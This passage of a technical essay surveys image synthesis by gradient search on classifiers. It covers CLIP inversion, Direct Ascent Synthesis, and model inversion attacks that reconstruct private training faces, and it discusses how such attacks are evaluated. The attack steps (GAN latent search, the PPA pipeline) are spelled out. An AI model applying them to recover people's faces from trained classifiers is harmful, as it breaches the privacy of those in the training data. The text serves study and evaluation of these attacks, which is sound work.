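This prior is less hand-designed than a smoothness penalty because the stored values summarise the training photographs. Networks without batch normalisation, including vision transformers, do not store these values.

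In IMAGINE, Wang and colleagues replaced the averages over the training set with statistics from one reference photograph, measured at four layers of the classifier. These statistics describe a whole layer rather than particular positions, so the search can move an object or change its outline while keeping its general appearance. The statistics alone did not produce realistic fine detail, so after 2,000 steps Wang and colleagues added a discriminator that compared small patches of the new image with patches of the reference, and trained it during another 2,000 steps of the search.

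### Images that match a sentence

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to search for an image of almost anything a sentence can describe. One of its two networks turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the other does the same for text. In training, OpenAI raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its caption, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their norms, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a caption for each class and picks the one most similar to the image.

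Early users of CLIP searched over the latent codes of a GAN, so the generator was responsible for much of the pictures' realism. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched over pixels instead. Starting from random noise, they maximised

cosine similarity of image embedding(A(x)) and text embedding(prompt)

where A is a random change of position, shape or colour, or added noise, chosen anew at each step. They also penalised abrupt differences and large pixel values. The search began at 64 × 64 pixels, moved to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and ended at 224 × 224, so it settled the coarse layout before it could add fine detail.

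The results included a recognisable portrait of the actor Hugh Jackman and a panda mixing chemicals. They also revealed associations that the prompts did not specify. When Kazemi and colleagues ran 100 searches for "A successful student in university", a different CLIP model classified 98% of the images as showing a man. An automatic safety checker flagged as unsafe 94 of the 100 images produced for one actress's name. The number of flagged images for celebrity names depended on the CLIP model's training dataset.

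An image could closely match its prompt and still have unsuitable content. The checker also flagged images for "A beautiful landscape" in three runs. The words closest to that prompt in CLIP's embedding space were harmless, but those closest to one of the resulting images included obscenities. The search had therefore found an image that matched both the prompt and unrelated words.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

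Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, replaced the gradual increase in resolution with a search at all resolutions at once. Their method has five steps:

1. Represent the image by a set of components P₁ to P₂₂₄, where Pᵣ is a colour image of r × r pixels. The smallest is a single pixel, and the largest has the full resolution of 224 × 224.
2. Enlarge all the components to full size, add them up and squash the result:

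   image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of the enlarged components)

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every pixel ends up between 0 and 1. The method then makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. To leave room for the shifts, the search works on a 336 × 336 pixel picture and crops the middle at the end. Using three CLIP models, the method computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and the target embedding. It adds up the gradients and updates all the components together, with a learning rate of 0.2, and repeats these steps 100 times.

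The search takes seconds on a single graphics processor. The target can be the embedding of a sentence or another image, or a weighted combination of several embeddings. Fort and Whitaker often included the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, because the words of the prompt otherwise tended to appear in the picture.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Using the random shifts, the added noise and the three CLIP models produced some structure, but the picture was still incoherent. Adding the components at many resolutions produced a natural-looking image. They present this comparison as three pictures, without measurements.

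In another experiment, Fort and Whitaker used the CLIP embedding of an existing image as the target. The embedding has 512 numbers and the image has 150,528, yet the reconstructions kept the main objects, the layout and much of the style, while the fine details differed between runs. They call this a compression of about 300 to 1, but that ratio doesn't measure information. At 16 bits each, 512 numbers occupy 1,024 bytes, which is enough for a rough thumbnail, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are largely redundant. The experiment still shows that CLIP's embedding retains more about layout and style than is needed to match a photograph with a short caption.

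The components change only the path of the search, as preconditioning does. They do not exclude noise-like images, because the largest component can represent almost any picture on its own. The method also has no penalty on unnatural images, so the allowed set C and the prior term R in the shared formula stay the same. The random shifts and noise do change the objective, since an image must now score well on average over many altered copies.

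### A calculation of the power spectrum

The power spectrum of an image shows how much energy it has at each frequency f. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/f². Fort and Whitaker found the same slope in their generated images and took it as evidence that the components steer the search towards natural pictures. The calculation below, which is not theirs, suggests that the slope could arise without any contribution from the network.

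Let g be the gradient with respect to the sum of the enlarged components, before the squashing. Write Uᵣ for the operation that enlarges the component Pᵣ, Uᵣᵀ for its transpose and η for the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to Pᵣ is Uᵣᵀg. One step on all the components therefore changes their sum by

η × (sum over r of UᵣUᵣᵀg)

One pixel of Pᵣ covers (224/r)² pixels of the full image. Uᵣᵀ adds up the gradient over that area, and Uᵣ copies the total back to every pixel in it. For a pattern coarse enough to fit on the r × r grid, this multiplies the gradient by about (224/r)². A pattern with f cycles across the image needs at least two pixels per cycle, so only components with r of at least 2f can contribute. The total multiplier is

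m(f) = sum of (224/r)² from r = 2f to r = 224 ≈ 224² × (1/(2f) − 1/224)

At frequencies well below the maximum of 112 cycles, the last term is small and m(f) is roughly proportional to 1/f. For example, m(f) is about 5,050 at 5 cycles, 2,350 at 10 and 1,050 at 20. Power is the square of magnitude, so a gradient with equal power at all frequencies produces a step whose power falls roughly as 1/f². Between 5 and 20 cycles, the full formula gives a slope of about −2.3, compared with the −2 that Fort and Whitaker reported.

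With the multiplier, the search makes large changes at low frequencies, where natural images vary most, and small ones at high frequencies. Rescaling had a similar effect in the two-coordinate example, where allowing for each coordinate's normal variation turned a faint perturbation into a change of identity.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that enlarging a component creates no finer patterns, that the components start at zero and that pixel values stay where tanh is close to a straight line. It applies to plain gradient descent, which Fort and Whitaker used. An optimiser that evens out the step sizes, such as Adam, would give a different slope.

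The least certain assumption is that the gradient's spectrum is flat. Fel and colleagues found that high frequencies persisted with a vision transformer even when the search favoured low ones, and the three CLIP models are also vision transformers. The random shifts may even out some of these patterns, but Fort and Whitaker do not report the gradient's spectrum. Running the same search with random noise in place of the gradient, or with an untrained network, could settle the question. If the slope stayed near −2, it would not be evidence about CLIP.

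A natural spectrum is also not enough for a good picture. Fel and colleagues fixed the spectrum to a natural one, then removed the other parts of their method one at a time. Without crops and noise, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rose from 208.1 to 324.5. The older frequency method, also without random alterations, scored 312.5. On this measure, fixing the natural magnitudes gave no advantage by itself. Recognisability depends mainly on the phases, which the search has to obtain from the network.

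### How much generative knowledge the pictures demonstrate

Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". A discriminative model is trained to tell inputs apart or match them with labels, rather than produce them. The best support for their claim is the content of the pictures. Summing enlarged components does not specify what a volcano or the Brazilian flag looks like, so the shapes must come from the CLIP models, wherever the spectrum comes from.

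Fort and Whitaker show 18 images for a range of prompts and four runs for each of two more prompts. They acknowledge that quality varies between runs and prompts, but they give no Fréchet Inception Distance, no test with an independent classifier and no ratings by people, so one cannot tell how often the method fails or whether it improves on earlier ones. In stating that traditional inversion produces adversarial patterns, they also overlook the recognisable images that Kazemi and colleagues had obtained from CLIP a year earlier.

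The comparison of three pictures does not separate the causes either. Fort and Whitaker say that neither the components nor the random shifts and noise are enough alone, but the comparison has no picture made with only the components. Other work suggests that the random changes contribute a good deal. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a search on ordinary CLIP models mainly produced noise, but an ordinary model could produce meaningful images when the search optimised many altered copies together. Adversarially trained CLIP models gave clearly better results.

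Fort and Whitaker also report that certain CLIP models worked very poorly for synthesis, and they could see no clear cause. Training a model to match images with text therefore does not reliably make its gradient useful for synthesis, which is a problem for a claim about all discriminative models. Kazemi and colleagues found that models with more training data gave better inversions, so differences in training data may partly explain the poor results. Architecture may also matter, since Fel and colleagues had trouble with newer networks. Fort and Whitaker do not identify the models that failed, so neither explanation can be checked against their cases.

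The claim also depends on what "generative" means. Strictly, a generative model represents a whole distribution, whereas Direct Ascent Synthesis finds individual images, and differences between its runs do not show that the images occur in the right proportions. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the gradients of some CLIP models contain enough information about the appearance of many things to produce recognisable images with only a weak prior. Fort and Whitaker note that the same models remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks that make small pixel changes. These results may not hold for a classifier trained on only 500 faces, like the firm's, because CLIP learned from a far larger and more varied collection.

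### Text and image representations by layer

Searching for an image that matches a sentence assumes that image and text embeddings are comparable. In CLIP, they occupy somewhat different regions, a separation called the modality gap. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* gives this gap as a likely reason why images recovered from text embeddings look less realistic than those recovered from image embeddings.

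Some researchers use a search to convert between text and image features without making a picture directly. *Cross the Gap* (2025) starts from an image and optimises a few invented "words", vectors that correspond to no real word, until the text embedding of "a photo of" followed by these words matches the image. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) searches in the other direction, from text to image features, and uses the result to guide a text-to-image model.

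Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), including Fort, used Direct Ascent Synthesis in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* to find where text and image representations begin to match inside a vision-language model. They mainly examined Gemma 3 4B, in which a vision encoder converts an image into patch representations and a 34-layer language model processes them together with text. "Layer one" is the first layer of the language model, so the vision encoder has already analysed the whole image by then. Earlier studies had found that text and image representations match only in the middle and late layers.

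For a concept such as "Jupiter", Wybitul and colleagues recorded the activations at the word and subtracted the average for 100 other words. For an image, they subtracted the activations of a plain grey image and then averaged over patches, giving more weight to those that resembled the concept or lay near the centre. They then searched for an image whose vector pointed in the same direction as the word's. The image had 448 × 448 pixels and was built from components at about every twentieth resolution. The search ran for 600 steps with half the noise that Fort and Whitaker had reported.

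Wybitul and colleagues repeated this for more than 100 concepts at seven layers. They asked GPT-5 ten times what each image showed, in one version with a hint such as "What animal is in the image?" and in another without one. They used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether the answers named the right concept.

With the hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals from layer 1, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost none of the famous people, nationalities or language-model tasks such as "summarizing" at any layer. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Each category contained only four to ten concepts, so the percentages are rough. In the late layers, GPT-5 recognised animals more often without the hint (35–40%) than with it (roughly 15–25%), although the hint should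 make the task easier.

Recognition fell sharply for nearly all categories at layers 15 and 20. To investigate, Wybitul and colleagues compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with those of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. At about the same layers, both words were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs, so maximising this similarity does little to steer a search towards a picture of fruit. Replacing the weighted average of patches with a plain one did not remove the drop. They found no such drop in another model, InternVL 3 8B, when they tested it on animals. A failed search therefore does not prove that text and images are unrelated at that layer, and they treat their results as a lower bound.

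Some of the successful images contained the concept's name or a written description of it instead of a picture. Such images appeared from layer 1 onwards and accounted for many of the recognised cities and objects in the test without hints. They suggest that the model connects written words in images with ordinary text, but they are weaker evidence that it connects the word with the object's appearance. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images.

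Fort and Whitaker also report that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 identified. They argue that recognition by an independent model is enough to show a match between text and image. However, they also cite adversarial images that work against GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, so two networks can agree about an image for reasons that a person cannot see. The clear pictures of animals are good evidence of a match at layer 1. When GPT-5 recognises an image but people do not, the search may have found either a faint picture of the concept or a pattern that misleads both models.

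## When a reconstructed face is a leak and when it only fools the classifier

If an attacker's search ends with a face that the firm's network confidently labels "Alice", the face may be hers, or it may be a stranger's face with the features the network responds to. Failures were usually easy to recognize in early attacks because they looked like noise. Once attackers began searching among the outputs of a face generator, failed searches also returned faces that looked like real people.

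### Pixel search on shallow and deep networks

MI-Face, the pixel search of Fredrikson and colleagues, starts from a blank image and runs for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if the classifier's confidence in the target person has not improved for 100 steps. They tried it on three networks they had trained on seven black-and-white portraits of each of 40 people. The networks were a softmax regression with no hidden layers, a perceptron with one and an autoencoder-based network with two.

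The softmax regression produced a face with sharp features in 1.4 seconds. The perceptron took about 21 minutes to produce a faint outline, and the autoencoder network's images were even blurrier. In the line-up test, workers could also answer that the person was not there. For the softmax images, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the target in up to 87% of the line-ups that included that person. The softmax model produced the best faces but was also the least accurate classifier, with an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 4.2% and 3.3% for the other two.

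The training rule for softmax regression suggests why the search worked there. The network has one list of weights per person, with one weight for each pixel. When training uses a photograph x, it changes the weights for person k by

η × (1 if x shows k, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability of k) × x

where η is the learning rate. If the weights start near zero, Alice's weights therefore become a sum of training photographs, with hers added and everyone else's subtracted. The gradient of the log-probability of "Alice" is her list of weights minus an average of all the lists, so a search from a blank image also builds up a mixture of training photographs. When the portraits have similar framing, such a mixture can look like a face.

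Deep convolutional networks have no single set of weights that covers a whole face. They apply small filters across the image, and the gradient changes at each of the many layers it passes back through. Zhang and colleagues ran the same pixel search against three deep face classifiers. The target models assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but the evaluation model classified none of them as the right person. Zhang and colleagues described these images as "adversarial examples" with no recognisable features of the private data.

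*SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction attacks, reports a similar failure at the pixel level. Images that MI-Face recovered from a deep network trained on celebrity faces had a structural similarity of only 0.01 to 0.02 to the training photographs, where identical images score 1. But low pixel similarity does not rule out a leak, because a shifted portrait can score low and still show the person.

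Fredrikson and colleagues had already needed an image prior to invert their deepest network. They searched over the codes of its first autoencoder layer, and at every step they decoded the code into an image, denoised and sharpened the image, and encoded it again. A generator trained on faces is a much stronger prior.

### Searching among generated faces

The attack by Zhang and colleagues has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of people who are not in the private set. Besides the usual GAN loss, the generator G is trained to increase

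‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

where z₁ and z₂ are two latent codes and F gives the target model's internal features. Without this term, many codes might produce faces with almost the same features, and the target model could not guide the search from one to another. The generator never sees the private photographs, but this term does adapt it to the target model.

The second stage is the search over latent codes described earlier. Attack accuracy rose from zero to 28% for the oldest of the three classifiers and to 44% and 46% for the two more advanced ones. More accurate classifiers now leaked more, in line with the theorem about predictive power. The 2015 attacks on deeper networks therefore probably produced poor images because the search was weak, not because those networks were better protected.

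The reconstruction with the lowest identity loss is the face that the target model matches most strongly to the target person, not necessarily the one that looks most like them. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) gave an example of three clearly different faces that all scored close to 1.0 for the same person, though none had that person's characteristic features. They pointed out that a classifier only has to learn some combination of features that nobody else in its training set has, and may ignore the rest of a person's appearance.

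Their own attack, known as PPA, tries to screen out such faces. It uses StyleGAN2, an existing face generator that needs no adaptation to the target model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 2,000 random faces and keep the 200 that the target model already scores highest for the chosen person.
2. Adjust the latent code of each face by gradient steps. At every step, crop the face at random before passing it to the target model.
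3. Cut 100 random patches from each finished face, resize them and average the target model's confidence over them.
4. Return the 50 faces with the highest averages.

PPA has no discriminator loss, because the discriminator would pull the faces towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss, because the fading gradient of that loss can leave a face with the wrong features it started with. PPA uses a distance from hyperbolic geometry instead:

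arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of class scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is a list with 0.9999 for the target person and zero for everyone else. The denominator becomes very small as u approaches v, so the remaining difference still produces a useful gradient.

Against a classifier of 530 actors and actresses from the FaceScrub dataset, PPA reached an attack accuracy of 88.46%, while the attack by Zhang and colleagues reached 13.11%. On another classifier, leaving out the final selection lowered PPA's accuracy from 93.95% to 80.46%. For the three misleading faces in the example, average confidence fell from near 1.0 to almost zero once Struppek and colleagues applied random transformations. The selection can therefore remove faces whose high confidence depends on exact framing, but it will keep a stranger's face that the classifier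 confidently labels as the target in every crop.

### What comes from the generator and what from the private photographs

Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that used only the public data, to separate what the generator supplies from what the target model reveals. With no other information about the person, the baseline produced realistic faces but had an attack accuracy of 0%, compared with 28% to 46% for the full attack. The difference must come from the target model, because the baseline had no access to it.

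The baseline did better when the attacker also had a damaged photograph of the target. When a mask hid the centre of the face, the baseline reached an attack accuracy of 34% using only public data and the visible pixels. Adding a ResNet-152 target model raised this to 80%. Reporting only the 80% would credit the classifier with many successes that were possible without it.

Accuracy on single attributes needs the same correction. Without a damaged photograph, the full attack was right about glasses in 90% of cases and the baseline in 78%. The attack was right about whether the person was male in 74% of cases and the baseline in 51%. The attack therefore added more information about sex than about glasses, although it was more accurate about glasses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends adjusting attribute accuracy for what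 the attacker could have guessed beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues separated the sources more sharply in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained the generator on digits from 0 to 4 and the target model on digits from 5 to 9, so the generator had never seen the private classes. The baseline did about as well as random guessing, yet the attack reached 80%, compared with 40% for pixel search.

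The generator can still limit how much of a leak is visible. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a different collection of faces, attack accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, but aligning and cropping the public photographs recovered much of the loss. A poor generator may be unable to change a nose in the direction given by the target model's gradient. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the classifier contains little information about a face or that the generator cannot draw what the classifier contains.

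All of these comparisons use an evaluation model to identify the person in the picture. The baseline shows that the target model contributed something the evaluation model recognises, but not whether a person would recognise it too.

### False positives as Type I adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues introduced the evaluation model as a safeguard. They expected some reconstructions to contain features that suit the target model but mean nothing to a person, and wanted a different network to catch them. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation*, an early version of their study of false positives, argued that this safeguard often fails. Their argument has three premises:

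1. A reconstruction that the networks label "Alice" but a person does not recognise as her is a Type I adversarial example.
2. Adversarial examples made against one network often work against similar networks.
3. The evaluation model is similar to the target model, because both learned to distinguish the same people from the same private photographs.

If all three hold, many faces that fool the target model will also fool the evaluation model, and attack accuracy will be too high.

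False positives from model inversion fit the definition of a Type I example, but the definition is easy to meet. Tang and colleagues defined these examples by a change from an image x to an image x′, and a model inversion attack has no original photograph of Alice to change. If any real photograph of her can serve as x, every false positive qualifies. So does an ordinary photograph of Alice's sister that the network confused with Alice, because the definition covers the disagreement between network and person, whatever its cause.

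Ho and colleagues say that both kinds of attack change a fixed network's input to maximise its confidence, but image synthesis by optimisation does too. Evidence about the cause therefore has to come from experiments.

Their main experiment compares failed reconstructions with ordinary photographs that do not show the target. In three set-ups, the evaluation model accepted 89.04%, 73.95% and 97.55% of the failed reconstructions, but only 0.94%, 0.22% and 0.00% of the ordinary photographs. A model prone to false matches in general would have accepted many of both, so something about the reconstructions, or the process that made them, causes the errors.

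This result rules out indiscriminate labelling, but at least two explanations remain. A failed reconstruction might contain patterns that only networks respond to, or it might be a near miss, with Alice's hair, jaw and approximate age but not quite her face. Randomly chosen photographs of other people are a weak control for near misses, because most of them look nothing like Alice. A better control would be photographs of people whom human judges rate as about as similar to her as the failed reconstructions are.

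The errors could also come from a shortcut that both networks share, without any pattern hidden from people. Suppose Alice is the only employee with red hair and round glasses. Both networks could identify her by that combination and ignore the shape of her face. They would then also identify a generated stranger with red hair and round glasses as Alice, much as in Tang and colleagues' toy example, where the network ignores a feature that the judge uses. "Type I adversarial example" would be a reasonable name for this result, although people can see the features that fool the networks.

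### Transfer from the target to the evaluation model

Zhang and colleagues' pixel search produced noise-like images that fooled the target models but never the evaluation model. This counts against a simple version of the transfer premise, because being accepted by one network was not enough for an image to transfer to another trained on the same people. The failures in Ho and colleagues' study came from face generators and transferred very often. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the transferred features are facial ones that both networks have learned to use. The studies also differ in their networks and image sizes.

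It is also unclear which kind of similarity matters. In one attack, the generator was trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, and the evaluation model was a version of the face recognition network FaceNet. The evaluation model accepted 69.73% of the failures from a target in the same FaceNet family, but 77.85% of those from a target with a different design, IR152. If shared architecture were the main cause, the rate should have been higher for the FaceNet target. Shared people and photographs are the more likely link, but the study did not vary these independently. One could test this with an evaluation model that had to distinguish Alice from a very different group of people, for whom the same shortcuts might not work.

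Ho and colleagues find further support in defences against model inversion. One defence trains only the later layers of the target model on private data, which makes its early layers differ from those of the evaluation model. With this defence, the evaluation model accepted 31.27% of failed reconstructions, down from 82.71%, as expected if fewer of them transferred. But it also accepted fewer successful reconstructions, 42.86% instead of 89.64%. Most of the effect was therefore a general drop in acceptance, which a less effective search could also have caused.

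The defence results show that the choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison between defences. The evaluation model counted 34.17% of attacks as successful against this defence and 43.47% against another, which removes some of the network's skip connections (links that let information bypass a layer). In the later version of their study, Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text. It counted 25.09% of attacks as successful against the first defence and 19.46% against the second, so the second now looked stronger.

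### Twenty-seven set-ups with a different judge

The multimodal model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each reconstruction, Ho and colleagues gave it four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same individual. They expected Gemini to share fewer errors with the target model because its training was much broader. They then treated Gemini's answers as correct to calculate the evaluation model's error rates in 27 set-ups.

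For PPA against a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy fell from 91.39% to 28.37% when Gemini replaced the usual evaluation model as the judge of success. The evaluation model accepted 94.58% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected. By Bayes' rule, acceptance by the evaluation model raises the chance that Gemini accepts a face only from about 28% to 29%, so in this set-up the usual measure of success is almost no help in predicting Gemini's verdict.

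The size of the correction varies greatly. The measured accuracy of PLGMI, an attack whose generator is trained with class labels, fell from 98.73% to 73.73% against a classifier trained on CelebA. No attack exceeded 80% accuracy in Gemini's evaluation, but several came close. Measured accuracy also fell for a classifier of dog breeds, from 81.98% to 74.58%, and the evaluation model counted 61.07% of the failures as successes. For an attack with access only to labels, it fell from 80.94% to 72.91%.

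These figures are only as reliable as Gemini's judgements. Ho and colleagues first checked it on real FaceScrub photographs, where it answered yes for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching pairs. The measured success rate was also fairly stable: 27.93 ± 0.38% across three choices of reference photographs, 29.19 ± 3.21% across three wordings of the question, and 29.08% with the newer Gemini 2.5. However, stable answers can still be wrong, and real photographs are an easier test than generated faces that an optimiser has pushed towards a particular person.

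The supplement to the later version therefore includes a check on reconstructions. Four people judged each of 300 images from ten set-ups, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the 62 images that people had accepted and 22.88% of the 153 that they had rejected. It thus accepted failed reconstructions about five times as often as real photographs of other people.

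That increase is consistent with near misses, since Gemini did not learn the target model's task. It could also mean that some misleading features affect Gemini too. Either way, the 4.41% error rate measured on real photographs underestimates the error on reconstructions.

With four yes-or-no answers per image, an image fails to reach the required agreement only if the judges split two against two. This happened for 85 of the 300 images (28%), compared with an expected 37.5% if all four judges had tossed a coin. People therefore found many of these images hard to judge, and the check leaves those images out.

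In another comparison in the supplement, Gemini accepted 15.13% of the reconstructions that humans had judged to be failures, and the usual evaluation model accepted 43.70%. The evaluation model was clearly worse, but its rate was about half the 90.09% in the PPA example. Gemini's 15.13% differs from the 22.88% in the other check, probably because the samples differed.

### Human and machine verdicts on the same attacks

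The early version of the study did not use Gemini. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered the same question about reconstructions from 28 set-ups, also with four real photographs for comparison. For many set-ups, the evaluation model's score is identical or nearly identical in the two versions, so the workers and Gemini probably judged the same or very similar images. Their verdicts sometimes differ widely:

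| Attack and target model | Photographs used to train the generator | Evaluation model | Workers | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FFHQ portraits | 91.39% | 67.50% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | MetFaces artworks | 72.50% | 62.14% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.73% | 75.53% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | FFHQ portraits | 88.67% | 69.40% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | 90.13% | 72.40% | 79.93% |
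| LOMMA, VGG16 | FFHQ portraits | 63.07% | 65.66% | 55.27% |

(The ResNet18 targets were trained on FaceScrub and the VGG16 targets on CelebA. IF-GMI and LOMMA are two further generator-based attacks. For IF-GMI, the evaluation model's score in the early version was 72.13%.)

For the PPA example, the workers' verdict implies a modest overestimate by the evaluation model, while Gemini's implies that most of the reported successes were false. The later check on 215 images does not explain the gap. If 67.50% of the faces were good and Gemini agreed with people as often as it did in that check, it should have accepted

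0.675 × 95.16% + 0.325 × 22.88% ≈ 72%

of them rather than 28.37%. In the other direction, an acceptance rate of 28.37% would imply that people consider only about 8% of the faces good. Gemini's error rates may vary between set-ups, since the check pooled ten of them. The two groups of human judges may also have applied different standards. In any case, 28.37% is an estimate that depends heavily on the judge.

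The row for artworks shows one way the standards might differ. A generator trained on painted and sculpted portraits can produce a face that resembles an actor but looks painted. Gemini's prompt listed age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses as differences to allow for, but not artistic style. A person may overlook the style when judging likeness, whereas Gemini may have answered no because of it.

Noise in the workers' answers would affect the early false positive rates as well. For the PPA set-up, the evaluation model accepted 92.52% of the images that workers had approved and 89.04% of those they had rejected. Two rates this similar could result from an uninformative evaluation model or from workers who often guessed. If workers often guessed, some of the images they rejected were good likenesses, which the evaluation model was right to accept. The rates of 89.04% and 97.55% in the comparison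 with ordinary photographs are the same as those the early version reported from the workers' labels, so this uncertainty applies to the main experiment too.

In the last row of the table, the evaluation model counted fewer successes than the workers did. It still accepted many images that the workers rejected, but it also rejected about 36% of those they accepted, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) gives a more extreme case of possible undercounting, where the same reconstructions had an attack accuracy of 43.0% with the usual evaluation model and 90.1% with an adversarially trained one.

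Other evidence indicates that many attacks do reveal real faces. Struppek and colleagues measured the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the target, using a FaceNet that had not been trained for the target model's task. For FaceScrub, the average distance was about 0.72 in PPA's standard test, compared with 0.63 for real photographs. In their comparison of attacks on a ResNet-18, the average was 0.74 for PPA and 1.26 for the attack by Zhang and colleagues. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) applied model inversion to models that process both images and text, and human annotators recognised the target in 53.42% to 61.21% of reconstructions.

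None of these human tests fully separates recognising a person from noticing a general resemblance. A line-up helps, because the judge has to choose between several people, but Fredrikson and colleagues picked the other faces at random. If the target is the only bearded man among five people, a judge can pick him out from a vague picture of a bearded man. A stricter line-up would use people of the same sex and similar age and colouring. It could also include faces from the same generator, made without the target model, to measure how often judges find a match by chance.

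A reconstruction that fails such a test may still disclose something private. The stranger with red hair and round glasses is not Alice, but the image reveals Alice's hair colour and that she wears glasses, provided these features came from the target model rather than the generator. Struppek and colleagues include characteristic features such as sex and hair colour in what an attack tries to recover, with identification as the ideal outcome. A yes-or-no test of identity does not measure this partial disclosure, while attack accuracy can count the same image as a complete success.

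## Why robust classifiers can generate images

Most of the searches described so far left the classifier unchanged and relied on an image prior to produce recognisable pictures. Adversarial training, developed as a defence against attacks, changes the classifier. Plain gradient ascent on a class score can then produce a recognisable picture with very little help from a prior.

### How adversarial training changes the input gradient

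Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst altered version of each image within a distance ε:

minimise, over the weights, the average of (max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y))

Each training step runs a short attack on the current network, usually projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered images their correct labels. The firm would look for a faint pattern that, when added to a photograph of Alice, makes its network label it "Bob", and then train the network to label the altered photograph "Alice".

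For a small ε under the Euclidean norm, the worst change to the input points along the input gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length. Adversarial training therefore acts much like ordinary training with a penalty on long input gradients. The scores must still change between Alice's photographs and Bob's, and the penalty is smaller when they change along directions in which the photographs lie far apart.

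In the earlier example with two coordinates, the best ordinary classifier has weights (2, 80), so it relies mainly on the faint second coordinate, and it is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can move each point by 0.2, its accuracy falls to about 9%. The best linear classifier under this attack has weights in the ratio 0.83 to 0.47. It is right about 80% of the time under attack and 85% without one. The angle between its gradient and the line from Bob's mean to Alice's is 24°, compared with 83° for the ordinary classifier. Training against moves of 0.5 would reduce the angle to about 6°.

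The new classifier is less accurate on unaltered data because it relies much less on the faint coordinate, which was the better predictor of the class. But a step along its gradient changes the coordinate that a person looks at.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for two Gaussian classes whose means and variances a model learns by maximum likelihood. When trained under attack, the model still learns the true means, but its estimate of the variances moves towards equal variance in every direction. In the worst case, the gradient then points closer to the line between the class means. They interpret adversarial training as imposing a prior on the features a classifier learns, so the prior is already in the weights before any search for an image begins.

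### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because ordinary classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they measure

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ

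A useful feature is robust if its robust usefulness is above zero, and non-robust otherwise. In the two-coordinate example with moves of up to 0.2, the first coordinate's usefulness falls from 0.71 to 0.57, so it is robust. The second coordinate predicts the label better on ordinary data, but its usefulness falls from 0.89 to −0.89 under attack, so it is non-robust and predicts the wrong label just as strongly.

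Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training data. In one experiment, they started from an image unrelated to a training image x and used gradient steps to change it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the result x's label, repeated this for the whole training set, and trained a new classifier on the results in the ordinary way. On the original test images, the new classifier had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they built the dataset with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness.

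They use Mahendran and Vedaldi's representation inversion. With the ordinary network, the optimised images tended to look more like the unrelated starting image than like x. A small change to a picture can make an ordinary network's activations match those of another photograph, so the search can match the activations of x without producing an image that looks like x.

The second experiment used wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a new class t, and labelled it t. To a person, nearly every label in the resulting training set was wrong. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels:

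| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
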